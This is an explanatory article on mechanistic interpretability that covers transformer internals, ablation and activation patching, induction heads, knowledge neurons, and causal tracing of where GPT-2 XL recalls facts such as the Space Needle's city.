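# Locating circuits in transformers and editing the facts they store

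## What a transformer is made of and how researchers intervene on it

A transformer is the type of neural network used in most current language models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It takes in text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. Engineers design its layout and training procedure, but training sets the numbers inside it, and nobody writes down what each number is for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work this out afterwards by examining the network's computations and relating them to its behaviour.

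From about 2020, some researchers in this field tried to find out which parts of a transformer carry out a given behaviour, such as completing a sentence about a building with the right city, and whether changing those parts would change the behaviour. Repairing one wrong fact in a model would be much cheaper than retraining it. A successful repair might also be evidence that the researchers had found the right parts, though researchers later disagreed about how good that evidence is.

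Much of the early work used GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019. These models are tiny by today's standards, but anyone can download them and examine their internals. The smallest, GPT-2 small, has 12 layers. The largest, GPT-2 XL, has 1.5 billion adjustable numbers.

### One prompt, from text to prediction

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses the example prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", for which the right next word is "Seattle".

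The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, but a rarer one such as "Needle" can take two. For each token, the model looks up a list of numbers, called the token's embedding, and adds a second list that encodes the token's position in the text. In GPT-2 small, the result is a vector of 768 numbers for each token.

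That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each position which every layer reads from and adds to. The term and the way of thinking that goes with it come largely from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, who described the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own. At any one position, layer l updates it like this:

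h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the residual stream after layer l, a(l) is what the layer's attention heads add, and m(l) is what its MLP layer adds. Nothing in the update overwrites the old value. So if the model has L layers, the final vector is simply the embedding plus everything that any layer has added along the way:

h(L) = h(0) + a(1) + m(1) + … + a(L) + m(L)

Much interpretability work relies on this sum, because it lets a researcher isolate one component's contribution and study what it alone does to the prediction. The sum also means that a component in layer 3 can directly affect one in layer 9, since its output stays in the stream unless a layer in between adds the negative. But later terms depend on earlier ones, so removing one term changes others, and a component's total effect can be quite different from its own entry in the sum.

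After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by the unembedding matrix. This gives a logit, or raw score, for every token in the vocabulary. To get probabilities, the model exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials.

In the Space Needle prompt, the model makes its prediction at the position of "downtown", several positions after the name of the building. Information about the building has to move to that last position, and at some point the model has to connect the building with its city. We can tell from the architecture which components can move this information, but not where the model makes that connection.

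### Attention heads and MLP layers

Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions. Each head multiplies the stream at every position by three matrices, giving a query, a key and a value. For position i, the head computes the dot product of the query at i with the key at i and at every earlier position, divides each result by a constant, and converts the results into weights that sum to one. These weights set how much position i takes from each position. The head's output at i is the weighted average of the values, multiplied by a fourth matrix that brings it back to the width of the stream. If the head at "downtown" puts most of its weight on the last token of "Needle", then most of what it adds at "downtown" is a transformed version of what the stream held at that token.

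Elhage and colleagues pointed out that an attention head does two separate jobs. The query and key matrices determine where the head reads from, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies. They also showed that the heads in a layer work independently and that their outputs add up, so researchers can treat each head as a separate component. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers.

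An MLP layer has no access to other positions. It takes the stream at one position, after attention has added its part, and computes

m = W₂ σ(W₁ x)

where x is the stream at that position, W₁ and W₂ are matrices, and σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. (Many models also add constant terms, which don't matter here.) One common choice of σ sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones alone. Without σ, the two matrices would collapse into one and the layer could only do linear arithmetic.

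A neuron is one of the numbers between the two matrices, together with the weights that lead into and out of it. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) gives a neuron's activation as σ(w·x), where x is the input and w is the neuron's row of the first matrix. The neuron adds this activation times c, its column of the second matrix, to the stream. The row determines which inputs activate the neuron, and the column determines what it then contributes. The first matrix usually expands the vector. In GPT-2 small, it maps the stream's 768 numbers to 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer.

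The formulas above leave out layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before it enters each component. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that, for any fixed input, most of this step can be folded into the neighbouring matrices, leaving a single scaling factor. Newer models depart further from the classic design. Llama 3 uses gated MLP layers, in which the product of two separate transformations of the input replaces the single σ(W₁ x). DeepSeek-V3 has many alternative MLP blocks per layer and sends each token through only a few of them. Both models keep the additive residual stream.

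### Activations, weights and facts

The entries of all these matrices are the model's weights. Training sets them, and after that they are the same for every prompt. Activations are the numbers the model computes anew for each prompt, including the residual stream, the neuron values, and the attention weights (which are activations despite their name).

Overwriting an activation affects only one run, which makes it a good way to find out what a component was doing on that prompt. Changing a weight has a lasting effect on every later prompt that uses that weight, including prompts about unrelated subjects. Meng and colleagues first intervened on activations to find where a fact seemed to be stored, then changed weights there.

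To study factual associations, researchers have represented a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). The prompt supplies the subject and relation, and the model has the association if it fills in the object correctly. This definition is based on behaviour, so it leaves open whether the triple is stored in one place in the weights, in many places, or in no identifiable place.

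Some behaviours don't involve a stored fact. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". The answer is in the prompt, so the weights don't need to store anything about Mary. The model has to pick the name that isn't the subject of the last clause.

To measure how well a model does this, researchers mostly use the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one (here, Mary minus John). A positive value means the model gives "Mary" the higher probability, and a value of 2 makes "Mary" about 7.4 times as probable as "John", because the ratio of their probabilities grows exponentially with the logit difference. A component that raises every name's logit equally doesn't change the difference, so the measure reflects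 how the model chooses between the two names. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives another reason to prefer the logit difference to probability. Components add to the stream and therefore, up to normalisation, to the logits. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started, so equal contributions can look very unequal when measured in probabilities.

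### Ablation and the problem of what to put in

The simplest intervention is ablation. The researcher runs the model on a prompt, replaces the output of one component, and checks how far the logit difference falls. A big fall suggests that the component mattered.

A transformer has no setting that marks a component as absent, so researchers who want to remove one have to replace its output with some other value, and zero is not neutral. Suppose a head adds a large vector to the residual stream that varies only slightly from prompt to prompt. Later layers were trained with that nearly constant vector present. Setting the head's output to zero, known as zero ablation, removes the constant part along with the variation, and the model may fail for reasons unrelated to the behaviour under study. Wang and colleagues raised this objection and reported that zero ablation gave them noisy results.

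Wang and colleagues instead used mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a set of reference prompts. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that this deletes the information that varies across the reference set and keeps whatever is constant. The choice of reference set therefore determines what the ablation removes. In sentences like the Mary and John one, some name always occurs twice, and the model needs that repetition to do the task. Averaging over such sentences would have kept the information that a name is repeated, so they averaged over sentences of the same form with three different names.

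An average can also be a value that the component never produces. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of outputs that lie on a circle, whose mean is at the centre. Taking the value from another prompt avoids this problem because the component did produce it, but that value carries the other prompt's information. A head that was passing on "Mary" now passes on "Alice" rather than nothing.

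*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates the two effects of replacing a component's output. The replacement deletes information about the current prompt, and it may also "spoof" the later layers by feeding them false or contradictory information. Only the damage from the deletion shows how much the component mattered. To isolate it, Li and Janson searched for the constant replacement that does the least damage. In GPT-2 small, on sentences like the Mary and John example, that constant did 11% as much damage as zero for the median component, 33% as much as the mean, and 18% as much as a value from a random other prompt. None of these replacements carries any information about the current prompt, so they all delete the same amount. By this measure, at least two thirds of the damage from the standard methods typically came from the replacement value and not from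 the loss of the component.

Researchers have not settled on a single convention. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) still uses zero for its main experiments, but it acknowledges that zero is arbitrary and repeats the experiments with the mean as a check.

### Activation patching in two directions

Ablation's second weakness is that it disturbs everything a component does at once. Activation patching is more selective. It replaces an internal value in one run of the model with the corresponding value from a run on another input. The researcher chooses the two inputs to differ only in the property being studied.

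*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the basic version of activation patching, which takes three runs. In the clean run, the model processes "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researcher saves its activations. In the corrupted run, the model processes the same sentence with a different landmark, such as one in Paris, whose name has the same number of tokens so that the positions line up. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher replaces one component's output with its saved value from the clean run. If the model answers "Seattle" again, that component's output carried information that matters for the answer.

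Researchers usually put the result on a scale:

score = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

LD is the logit difference, here the Seattle logit minus the Paris logit. A score of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. Say the difference is +3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 0 in the patched run. The score is then 0.5, which could mean that the patch restored half of the clean behaviour, or that it damaged the model so badly that neither city stands out. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about the second case, a false positive, and advise looking at the two answers separately.

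The prompt that supplies the patch determines what an experiment can find. If the starting prompt is "The Colosseum is in", a patch from "The Louvre is in" picks out the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while a patch from the Italian translation picks out the parts that track the language. Parts that behave the same on both prompts don't show up, even if the model depends on them heavily.

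Researchers can also patch in the other direction, putting a corrupted value into the clean run. This tests whether the clean value was necessary for the behaviour, whereas restoring a clean value in a corrupted run tests whether that value is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. The two tests can give different results. Suppose the model needs both component A and component B to produce "Seattle". Restoring either one alone has no effect because the other is still corrupted, so a researcher who only restores values would miss both. Corrupting either one breaks the answer and reveals that the component matters. If A and B are instead redundant, so that either is enough, corrupting one at a time has no effect, but restoring either one brings the answer back.

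Sufficiency also doesn't show that a component did most of the computation. A component in layer 20 computes its clean value from the clean values of earlier components. Restoring that value also restores the results of all the earlier computation that passes through it, so the patch can succeed even if layers 1 to 19 did most of the computation.

Causal tracing is a variant of the method that corrupts the subject of the prompt with random noise instead of replacing it with another subject. Another variant, path patching, limits the patch to chosen routes between components.

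Patching one component at a time identifies components that may contribute to a behaviour. Researchers make a larger claim when they say that some of these components, together with the connections between them, form a circuit, meaning a subset of the model's parts and connections that carries out one behaviour. To test a proposed circuit, they replace the values everywhere outside it with averages or with values from other prompts, then check how closely what is left reproduces the whole model's behaviour. They call this closeness faithfulness. The problems with choosing replacement values are greater in this test because most of the model is replaced.

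## Attention heads as algorithms and MLP layers as memories, 2020 to 2022

Between 2020 and 2022, researchers made the first detailed claims about what attention heads and MLP layers do. They described certain heads as steps in a small algorithm that continues repeated text, and MLP layers as memories in which a few neurons might hold a fact such as the location of the Space Needle. The account of the heads has held up better than the account of the MLP layers.

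### Where a head attends and what it copies

Elhage and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, started with toy transformers that had one or two layers of attention heads and no MLP layers. A head's two jobs, choosing where to read and what to copy, correspond to two products of its four matrices. If x(i) is the residual stream at position i, the attention score between positions i and j is, up to a constant,

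score(i, j) = x(i)ᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x(j)

With A(i, j) for the resulting attention weights, the head's output is

output(i) = Σⱼ A(i, j) W_O W_V x(j)

Elhage and colleagues called the product of the query and key matrices the QK circuit, and the product of the output and value matrices the OV circuit. "Circuit" here means only a product of matrices, not a circuit for a whole behaviour. The split makes the model easier to analyse. If a researcher records the attention weights in one run and holds them fixed in a second, the logits of an attention-only model in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens.

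In a one-layer model, the heads read only token embeddings, so each circuit can be written as a table with an entry for every pair of tokens. The QK table shows which earlier tokens a given token attends to, and the OV table shows which next tokens become more likely as a result. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, too many to read, but the largest entries are informative. Most of them describe copying, in which the head attends to an earlier token and raises that same token's logit. By one summary measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model did a significant amount of copying.

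The tables also explain an odd kind of mistake. Suppose a single head makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at". The information the head copies from "keep" depends only on "keep", and the word "in" or "at" only affects how strongly the head attends to it. So the head must also make "bay" more likely after "keep … in" and "mind" more likely after "keep … at". Elhage and colleagues found many errors of this kind in the weights.

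In a two-layer model, the outputs of layer-1 heads can feed into a layer-2 head's queries, keys or values, which Elhage and colleagues called Q-, K- and V-composition. Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends. V-composition changes what the later head passes on, so information can move from one position to a second and then to a third.

### How an induction head continues a pattern

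The main discovery in the two-layer models was the induction head. If a text contains token A followed by token B, and later A again, an induction head makes B more likely to come next. Take the opening of the first Harry Potter book, which mentions "Mrs Dursley" and soon afterwards has "Mrs" again. Here A is "Mrs" and B is "Dursley" (treated as one token for simplicity). The mechanism needs two heads:

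1. In layer 1, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one just before it. At "Dursley", it adds a transformed copy of "Mrs" to the stream. The stream there now encodes the token "Dursley" and also the information that "Mrs" preceded it.
2. In layer 2, the induction head computes a query at the second "Mrs". Its key matrix reads the part of the stream that the previous-token head wrote to, so the key at "Dursley" encodes "Mrs". The query and the key match, and the head puts most of its attention weight on "Dursley".
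3. The induction head's OV circuit copies the token it attends to, which raises the logit of "Dursley".

The induction head needs the shifted key because a head that compared "Mrs" with the earlier tokens themselves would attend to the first "Mrs", one position too early. The shift is a case of K-composition. The one-layer models had no induction heads because nothing had written "Mrs" into the residual stream at "Dursley" before their only layer of heads read it.

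None of these steps depends on which tokens A and B are. Elhage and colleagues therefore tested the heads on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually follow others doesn't help. The induction heads still attended to the right tokens.

Elhage and colleagues also checked the heads' weights. A matrix that copies should raise the logits of the same combination of tokens it reads, which corresponds to positive eigenvalues. The induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues both in their OV circuits and in the part of their QK circuits that runs through the previous-token head, whereas a random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. Positive eigenvalues are good evidence of copying but not proof, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some tokens it reads. They later corrected one diagram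 after finding a bug in their code. The corrected version kept the link to the previous-token head but showed more composition than they had reported, with two of the induction heads also relying on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

Other models can produce the same behaviour in another way. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports signs of a mechanism in GPT-2 that uses positions. In this mechanism, an earlier head attends from the second "Mrs" to the first and copies its position, and the induction head shifts that position forward by one. Finding an induction head therefore doesn't show which circuit produces it. It also doesn't show what a larger circuit uses the head for, since Wang and colleagues found induction heads serving a different purpose in the Mary and John sentence.

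### Induction heads and in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, by which they meant a model's ability to predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. They called their evidence for this proposal preliminary and indirect.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" defines an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens, because the weights of large models couldn't be traced. The head must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current one, and it must raise the logit of the token it attends to. The paper measures in-context learning by comparing the average loss at the 50th token of a text with the average loss at the 500th. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

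"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022) examined 34 transformers at many points during training, from one-layer models up to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. It scored in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. In every model with more than one layer, this score rose abruptly early in training, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. At 0.4, the model gives the correct 500th token about one and a half times the probability it gives the correct 50th token (as a geometric average). Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training curve showed a visible bump. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning.

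Predictions for individual tokens changed as expected from the mechanism. In the Harry Potter paragraph, the models got better at completing "The Dursleys" after the name had appeared, but worse at predicting the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

The timing shows only a correlation between the heads and in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues noted that both might depend on something else the model learns in this window, such as how to combine layers at all. They ran two kinds of experiment to get stronger evidence of causation.

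In the first, they changed the architecture so that each key became a mixture of the current position's key and the previous one's:

k′(j) = s k(j) + (1 − s) k(j−1)

Training sets the mixing weight s, between 0 and 1, for each head. The mixing gives a head the shifted key without a previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. These results fit the claim well, though they mainly show that induction is enough to produce the jump in small models.

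In the second experiment, an ablation, removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all in-context learning. Removing them from small models with MLP layers also reduced it, but the size of the heads' contribution was harder to judge because MLP layers process the heads' output.

Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for the large models and only about 15 snapshots of each from training. With so few snapshots, it is less surprising that two changes seem to coincide. They found heads in the 13-billion-parameter model that met the behavioural definition and also did something more abstract. One attended to the matching word in an earlier translation of the same sentence. Another put about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the right category in a made-up labelling task. These cases make the claim plausible for large models, but they don't show how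 much of those models' in-context learning comes from such heads. Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence for the claim in large models as correlational.

Later work supports the link. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), the loss of small transformers trained on a synthetic task dropped suddenly to nearly zero as induction circuits formed. Cutting the direct connection from the layer-1 heads to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, so by the end of training those heads affected accuracy only through the layer above.

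The broader claim has held up less well, largely because "in-context learning" has two meanings. Many researchers use it for few-shot learning, where the prompt gives several worked examples of a task and the model completes a new one. Olsson and colleagues' score measures something else. After the jump, it is nearly the same for a two-layer model as for one with 13 billion parameters, although large models are far better at learning tasks from examples.

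Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, separated the two meanings in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose outputs encode which task the examples demonstrate. To find function vector heads, they averaged a head's output over prompts for a task and patched that average into prompts whose example answers they had shuffled. If this made the right answer more likely, the head's output carried information about the task.

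The two groups had little or no overlap, but heads that scored high on one measure tended to score fairly high on the other. This correlation had misled earlier ablation studies. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads but kept the top function vector heads, few-shot accuracy in models above a billion parameters fell about as much as when they ablated random heads. Ablating function vector heads while keeping the top induction heads reduced accuracy substantially. On the loss-based score, induction heads mattered more in all but the smaller models, though the gap shrank with scale. They also found that many function vector heads begin as induction heads during training, but never the reverse. They speculate that induction, the simpler mechanism, helps the model learn the function vector mechanism.

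*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar division. In all three models it tested, removing function vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did. In two of them, one grown in depth during training and one that runs some layers repeatedly, induction heads mattered more for tokens late in a long text. The mechanism of induction heads is well established, and they help large models use earlier text, but they probably aren't the main reason those models can learn a task from examples.

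### MLP layers as key-value memories

Elhage and colleagues had made little headway with MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. A year earlier, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, had proposed a way to read them. They started from the MLP formula, written as a sum over neurons:

m = Σᵢ σ(kᵢ · x) vᵢ

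Geva and colleagues called kᵢ, neuron i's row of the first matrix, a key, and vᵢ, its column of the second, a value. (These are different from the keys and values in attention heads.) This description follows from algebra alone and applies to any two-matrix network of this form. Their empirical claim was that each key detects a recognisable pattern in the text, and that the corresponding value favours the tokens likely to follow it.

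They tested the first part on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons per layer. They picked 10 neurons at random from each layer, 160 in all. For each neuron, they ran the model on every prefix of every training sentence and kept the 25 prefixes that activated it most. Graduate students in language processing looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25 and labelled each pattern as shallow, such as a shared last word, or semantic, such as a shared topic.

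The annotators found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the texts fitted some pattern. One neuron in layer 1 responded to texts ending in "substitutes", one in layer 13 to texts that broke off inside a range of times, and one in layer 16 to texts about television shows. Shallow patterns dominated up to layer 9, and semantic ones became more common from layer 10.

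This is decent evidence that the neurons respond to something people can recognise, though only one annotator read each neuron's texts, so it's unclear whether a second would have found the same patterns. The method also covers only the 25 texts that activate each neuron most, from a training set of over 100 million tokens, and a neuron might respond more weakly to many unrelated things. Even in these texts, annotators found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, so it's hard to say that a neuron detects just one thing.

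The evidence for the second part is thinner. Geva and colleagues multiplied each value by the unembedding matrix, as if it were the final residual stream, and took the highest-scoring token. They then checked whether that token came next in the text that most activated the neuron. It almost never did in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 the agreement rose, but only to 3.5%, compared with the 0.0004% they give for random guessing.

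The test is strict because it requires one exact token from one text. Of the 100 values that gave the highest probability to a single token, 46 matched the next token in at least one of their neuron's top 50 texts. For example, the value of one neuron in layer 15 favoured "each", which was the next word in 68% of that neuron's top texts. The low agreement in the early layers may also come from the method, which assumes that those layers use the same directions for tokens as the output.

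Even where keys and values agree, a layer usually produces its output by adding up hundreds of values rather than looking up one, which makes it harder to find a fact in any single value. A typical text activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top token differed from the top token of every neuron in it.

### Neurons that seem to hold facts

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) studied facts rather than text patterns. They used BERT, a Google model that fills in a missing word using the text on both sides of it. It has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each. For a fact such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin), they gave the model "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank, and looked for the neurons that contributed most to "Dublin".

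They scored each neuron with integrated gradients. Let P(w) be the probability of the right answer when the researcher sets the neuron's activation to w, and let w̄ be its actual activation. The score is

score = w̄ ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα

The derivative P′ measures how fast the probability changes as the activation changes. The integral adds up these changes as α goes from 0 to 1 and the activation rises from zero to its actual value. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral in 20 steps. Since the formula varies only one neuron, the integral equals P(w̄) − P(0), the drop in the answer's probability when a researcher zero-ablates that neuron.

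A neuron could score high on one prompt because of the prompt's grammar or wording, so the researchers scored the neurons on several differently worded prompts for the same fact and kept only those that scored high on most of them. This left 4.13 neurons per fact on average, mostly in the top layers. They had adjusted the filter until the average fell between two and five, so the count is less informative than the small overlap between facts. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, and two facts with different relations shared 0.09.

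Dai and colleagues called these knowledge neurons and tested them by changing their activations:

| Change to the neurons | Neurons chosen by the attribution score | Neurons chosen by high activation |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |

The figures are average relative changes in the probability of the right answer. A probability of 0.60 would fall to about 0.43 with the answer's neurons set to zero. The suppression result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the method picked these neurons for how much the answer depends on them. Doubling their activations is a better test, because the selection didn't guarantee that the probability would keep rising.

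Dai and colleagues also collected web text and hid one word in each passage. The neurons' average activation was 0.485 in passages that contained, for example, both Ireland and Dublin, with "Dublin" hidden. It was 0.019 in passages that only had to contain Ireland, with a random word hidden. A neuron that promotes the word "Dublin" could also produce that difference. But among passages with both names, those that activated the neurons most stated that Dublin is the capital, and those that activated them least did not, which is better evidence that the neurons respond to the relation. Changing the neurons' values to favour a new answer was a weak way to edit facts, making that answer the top prediction only 34.4% of the time.

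### Facts or patterns of words

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, ran the same search on a rule of grammar instead of a fact about the world. English requires "this" or "that" before a singular noun and "these" or "those" before a plural one. Using a standard set of 1,000 sentence pairs, they looked for BERT neurons that contribute to the right choice, and found one for the plural and one for the singular. The search identified the plural neuron for every noun paired with "these" or "those", and the singular neuron for 93% of nouns paired with "this" and 75% of nouns paired with "that".

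Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words less likely, including words such as "both" and "several" that the search had not used. The method also located facts and grammar in the same top layers, with similar concentration. Because it can find a few neurons for a grammar rule as easily as for Ireland's capital, finding such neurons is not evidence that a model stores its facts in a special place.

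Their second objection is that the neurons track which words tend to occur together. Zeroing the plural neuron also lowered the probability of "scattered", which is grammatical before a singular noun (as in "scattered rioting") but occurs more often before plural ones. If the neuron encoded the grammatical rule, zeroing it should not have changed that probability.

The third objection is that the effect is small. Zeroing the neurons shifted the probabilities but overturned at most 5.2% of the model's choices between the right and the wrong form. Niu and colleagues concluded that the rest of the model determines the final choice, and that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

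The first two objections seem stronger than the third. Removing one of several redundant groups of neurons will rarely change the answer, even if that group stores the association. Whether a stored pattern counts as knowledge depends partly on what one requires of knowledge. For someone who only wants to change "Seattle" to "Rome" after "The Space Needle is in", a pattern of words might be enough, as long as the change carries over to other phrasings.

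The neurons may not support the right answer in other models. *Darkness Visible* (2026) reports that zeroing neurons found with Dai and colleagues' method made the right answer more likely in 17 of 20 factual prompts, by up to 24.3 percentage points. It attributes this to the neurons' usual effect, which is to favour common function words such as "the" over rarer factual completions.

A more recent search, for neurons that respond to particular entities, was more successful. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) varied what the prompts asked about a person or place, whereas Dai and colleagues had varied the wording of one fact. For each of 200 well-known entities, they picked the neuron that responded most strongly and consistently to the name. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, 99% of these neurons were in the first six layers, while Dai and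 colleagues had found theirs in the top layers of BERT.

Multiplying the activation of the neuron for Barack Obama by −3 lowered a normalised score for recalling facts about Obama from 1 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed this kind of test. A negative multiplier pushes the residual stream in the opposite direction instead of only removing the neuron's signal, so the test may overstate how much the model depends on the neuron.

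Yona and colleagues therefore also tried the reverse. They replaced the name in a question with "X", set the internal values there to an average over entities, and switched on the named entity's neuron. On questions the model could answer with the name present, the right answer was then among its top five predictions 63.3% of the time, against 1.8% with another entity's neuron. The effects were weaker in the other six models they tried. Where the effects hold, they show that a single early neuron can be enough to specify which entity a question is about, but not where the model retrieves facts about that entity, such as the Space Needle being in Seattle.

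## Causal tracing and the location of a recalled fact, 2022

Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing to find where a model retrieves a fact, such as the Space Needle's city. They corrupted the building's name in the model's input, then restored the internal values one place at a time to see which restorations brought back "Seattle". In GPT-2 XL, restoring values worked best at the end of the prompt, as expected, and in the middle layers at the last token of the name. They concluded that the middle MLP layers look up facts about the subject at the name's last token. Later experiments mostly support a role for MLP layers there, but suggest the location is less precise than it first appeared.

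### Three runs and two effects

Like other forms of activation patching, causal tracing compares a clean run, a corrupted run and a run with one clean value restored. For the corrupted run, Meng and colleagues added normally distributed noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings. They left the rest of the prompt intact, so the model still had the information that the answer should be a place, but had lost much of the information about which building the prompt named. In the restored run, they added the noise again but overwrote the residual stream at one token and one layer with its value from the clean run.

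They then compared the probability of the right answer across the runs:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

The total effect is how much the noise lowers the probability, and the indirect effect is how much restoring one state raises it again. Both terms come from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for measuring how much of a cause's influence passes through an intermediate variable.

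In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) report that, for the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run. The total effect is therefore 0.922. Suppose restoring the layer-10 state at the last token of "Needle" raises the probability to 0.401 (an invented value). The indirect effect of that state is then 0.400, or 43% of the total effect. The prompt has nine tokens, so a full map of a 28-layer model takes 252 restored runs, one for each token at each layer.

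The indirect effects in such a map don't add up to the total effect. The residual stream at layer 10 still contains most of what it contained at layer 9, so restoring either state brings back much of the same information.

### An early site and a late site

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that the 48-layer GPT-2 XL completed correctly. They repeated each corrupted run with ten samples of noise. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.47%, and they report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

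Restoring a single state had large effects in two places. One was the last layers at the last token of the prompt, which they called the late site. This was no surprise, because the model reads its prediction from there. The other, the early site, was in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, and they described it as a new discovery. The average indirect effect there peaked at 8.7 points in layer 15, nearly half of the total effect. (An appendix gives a restored probability of 15.0%, which would make the peak 6.5 points.)

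The architecture helps explain why there are two sites. In the lower layers, a repair at the building's name can still affect the prediction, because attention heads have not yet copied much from the name to the end of the prompt. Once they have copied the damaged information, a repair at the name no longer helps.

Individual facts vary a lot around these averages. When Meng and colleagues picked the best layer for each fact separately, restoring one state at the last subject token raised the probability to 19.5% on average, so the best layer must differ between facts. The decisive token isn't always the last one in the subject either. It was "Windows" for the maker of Windows Media Player and "Mitsubishi" for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric. In one low-confidence case, no token in the subject's name was decisive, and the model's prediction of "piano" seemed to come from the word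 "performing" in the prompt.

To separate the contributions of attention heads and MLP layers, Meng and colleagues restored only the MLP outputs or only the attention outputs. Restoring a single layer's output generally had a negligible effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers at once. At the last subject token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLP outputs and 1.6 points for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, where restoring ten attention layers centred on layer 32 raised the probability to 16.5%, a gain of about 8 points.

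The 8.7 and 6.6 points are not directly comparable because the first comes from restoring one state, which contains the sum of everything earlier layers added at that token, and the second comes from restoring ten MLP outputs together.

### Cutting the path through the MLP layers

The early site could have a simpler explanation than a lookup in the MLP layers. Attention heads at the end of the prompt might read the building's name directly from the residual stream, and the model might find the city only at that later position. Restoring the stream at the name would then bring back "Seattle" even if the MLP layers at the name did nothing useful.

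To test this, Meng and colleagues restored the clean states again, this time holding the MLP outputs at the subject token fixed at their values from the corrupted run. The clean information could still travel along the residual stream and through attention, but it could no longer change the MLP outputs at that token.

When Meng and colleagues froze the MLP outputs, states in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. A clean copy of the name in a low layer therefore helps only if later MLP layers can process it, and by the higher layers this processing has already happened. Freezing the attention outputs instead produced no similar gap.

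This is better evidence for the MLP layers' role than the comparison of 6.6 with 1.6 points, because it shows that the information has to pass through them. But the experiment froze all the MLP layers at the token together, so it can't show that any one of them is necessary. It also can't distinguish retrieving a fact from recognising a name. If the MLP layers only combined "Space" and "Needle" into a representation of one building, and later components supplied the city, cutting the MLP path would have much the same effect. Neurons of the kind Yona and colleagues later found for particular entities could do this recognition.

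### The localised factual association hypothesis

Meng and colleagues proposed that each middle MLP layer takes in a representation of the subject and outputs properties of it that the model has memorised. These outputs accumulate in the residual stream, and attention in higher layers copies the result to the prompt's last token. The hypothesis places a factual association in the middle MLP layers, at the point where the model processes the subject's last token.

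At "Needle", the model hasn't yet processed "is in downtown", the words that show the prompt is about location. If the hypothesis is right, the MLP layers must therefore add several properties of the building, and the model must select the relevant one later.

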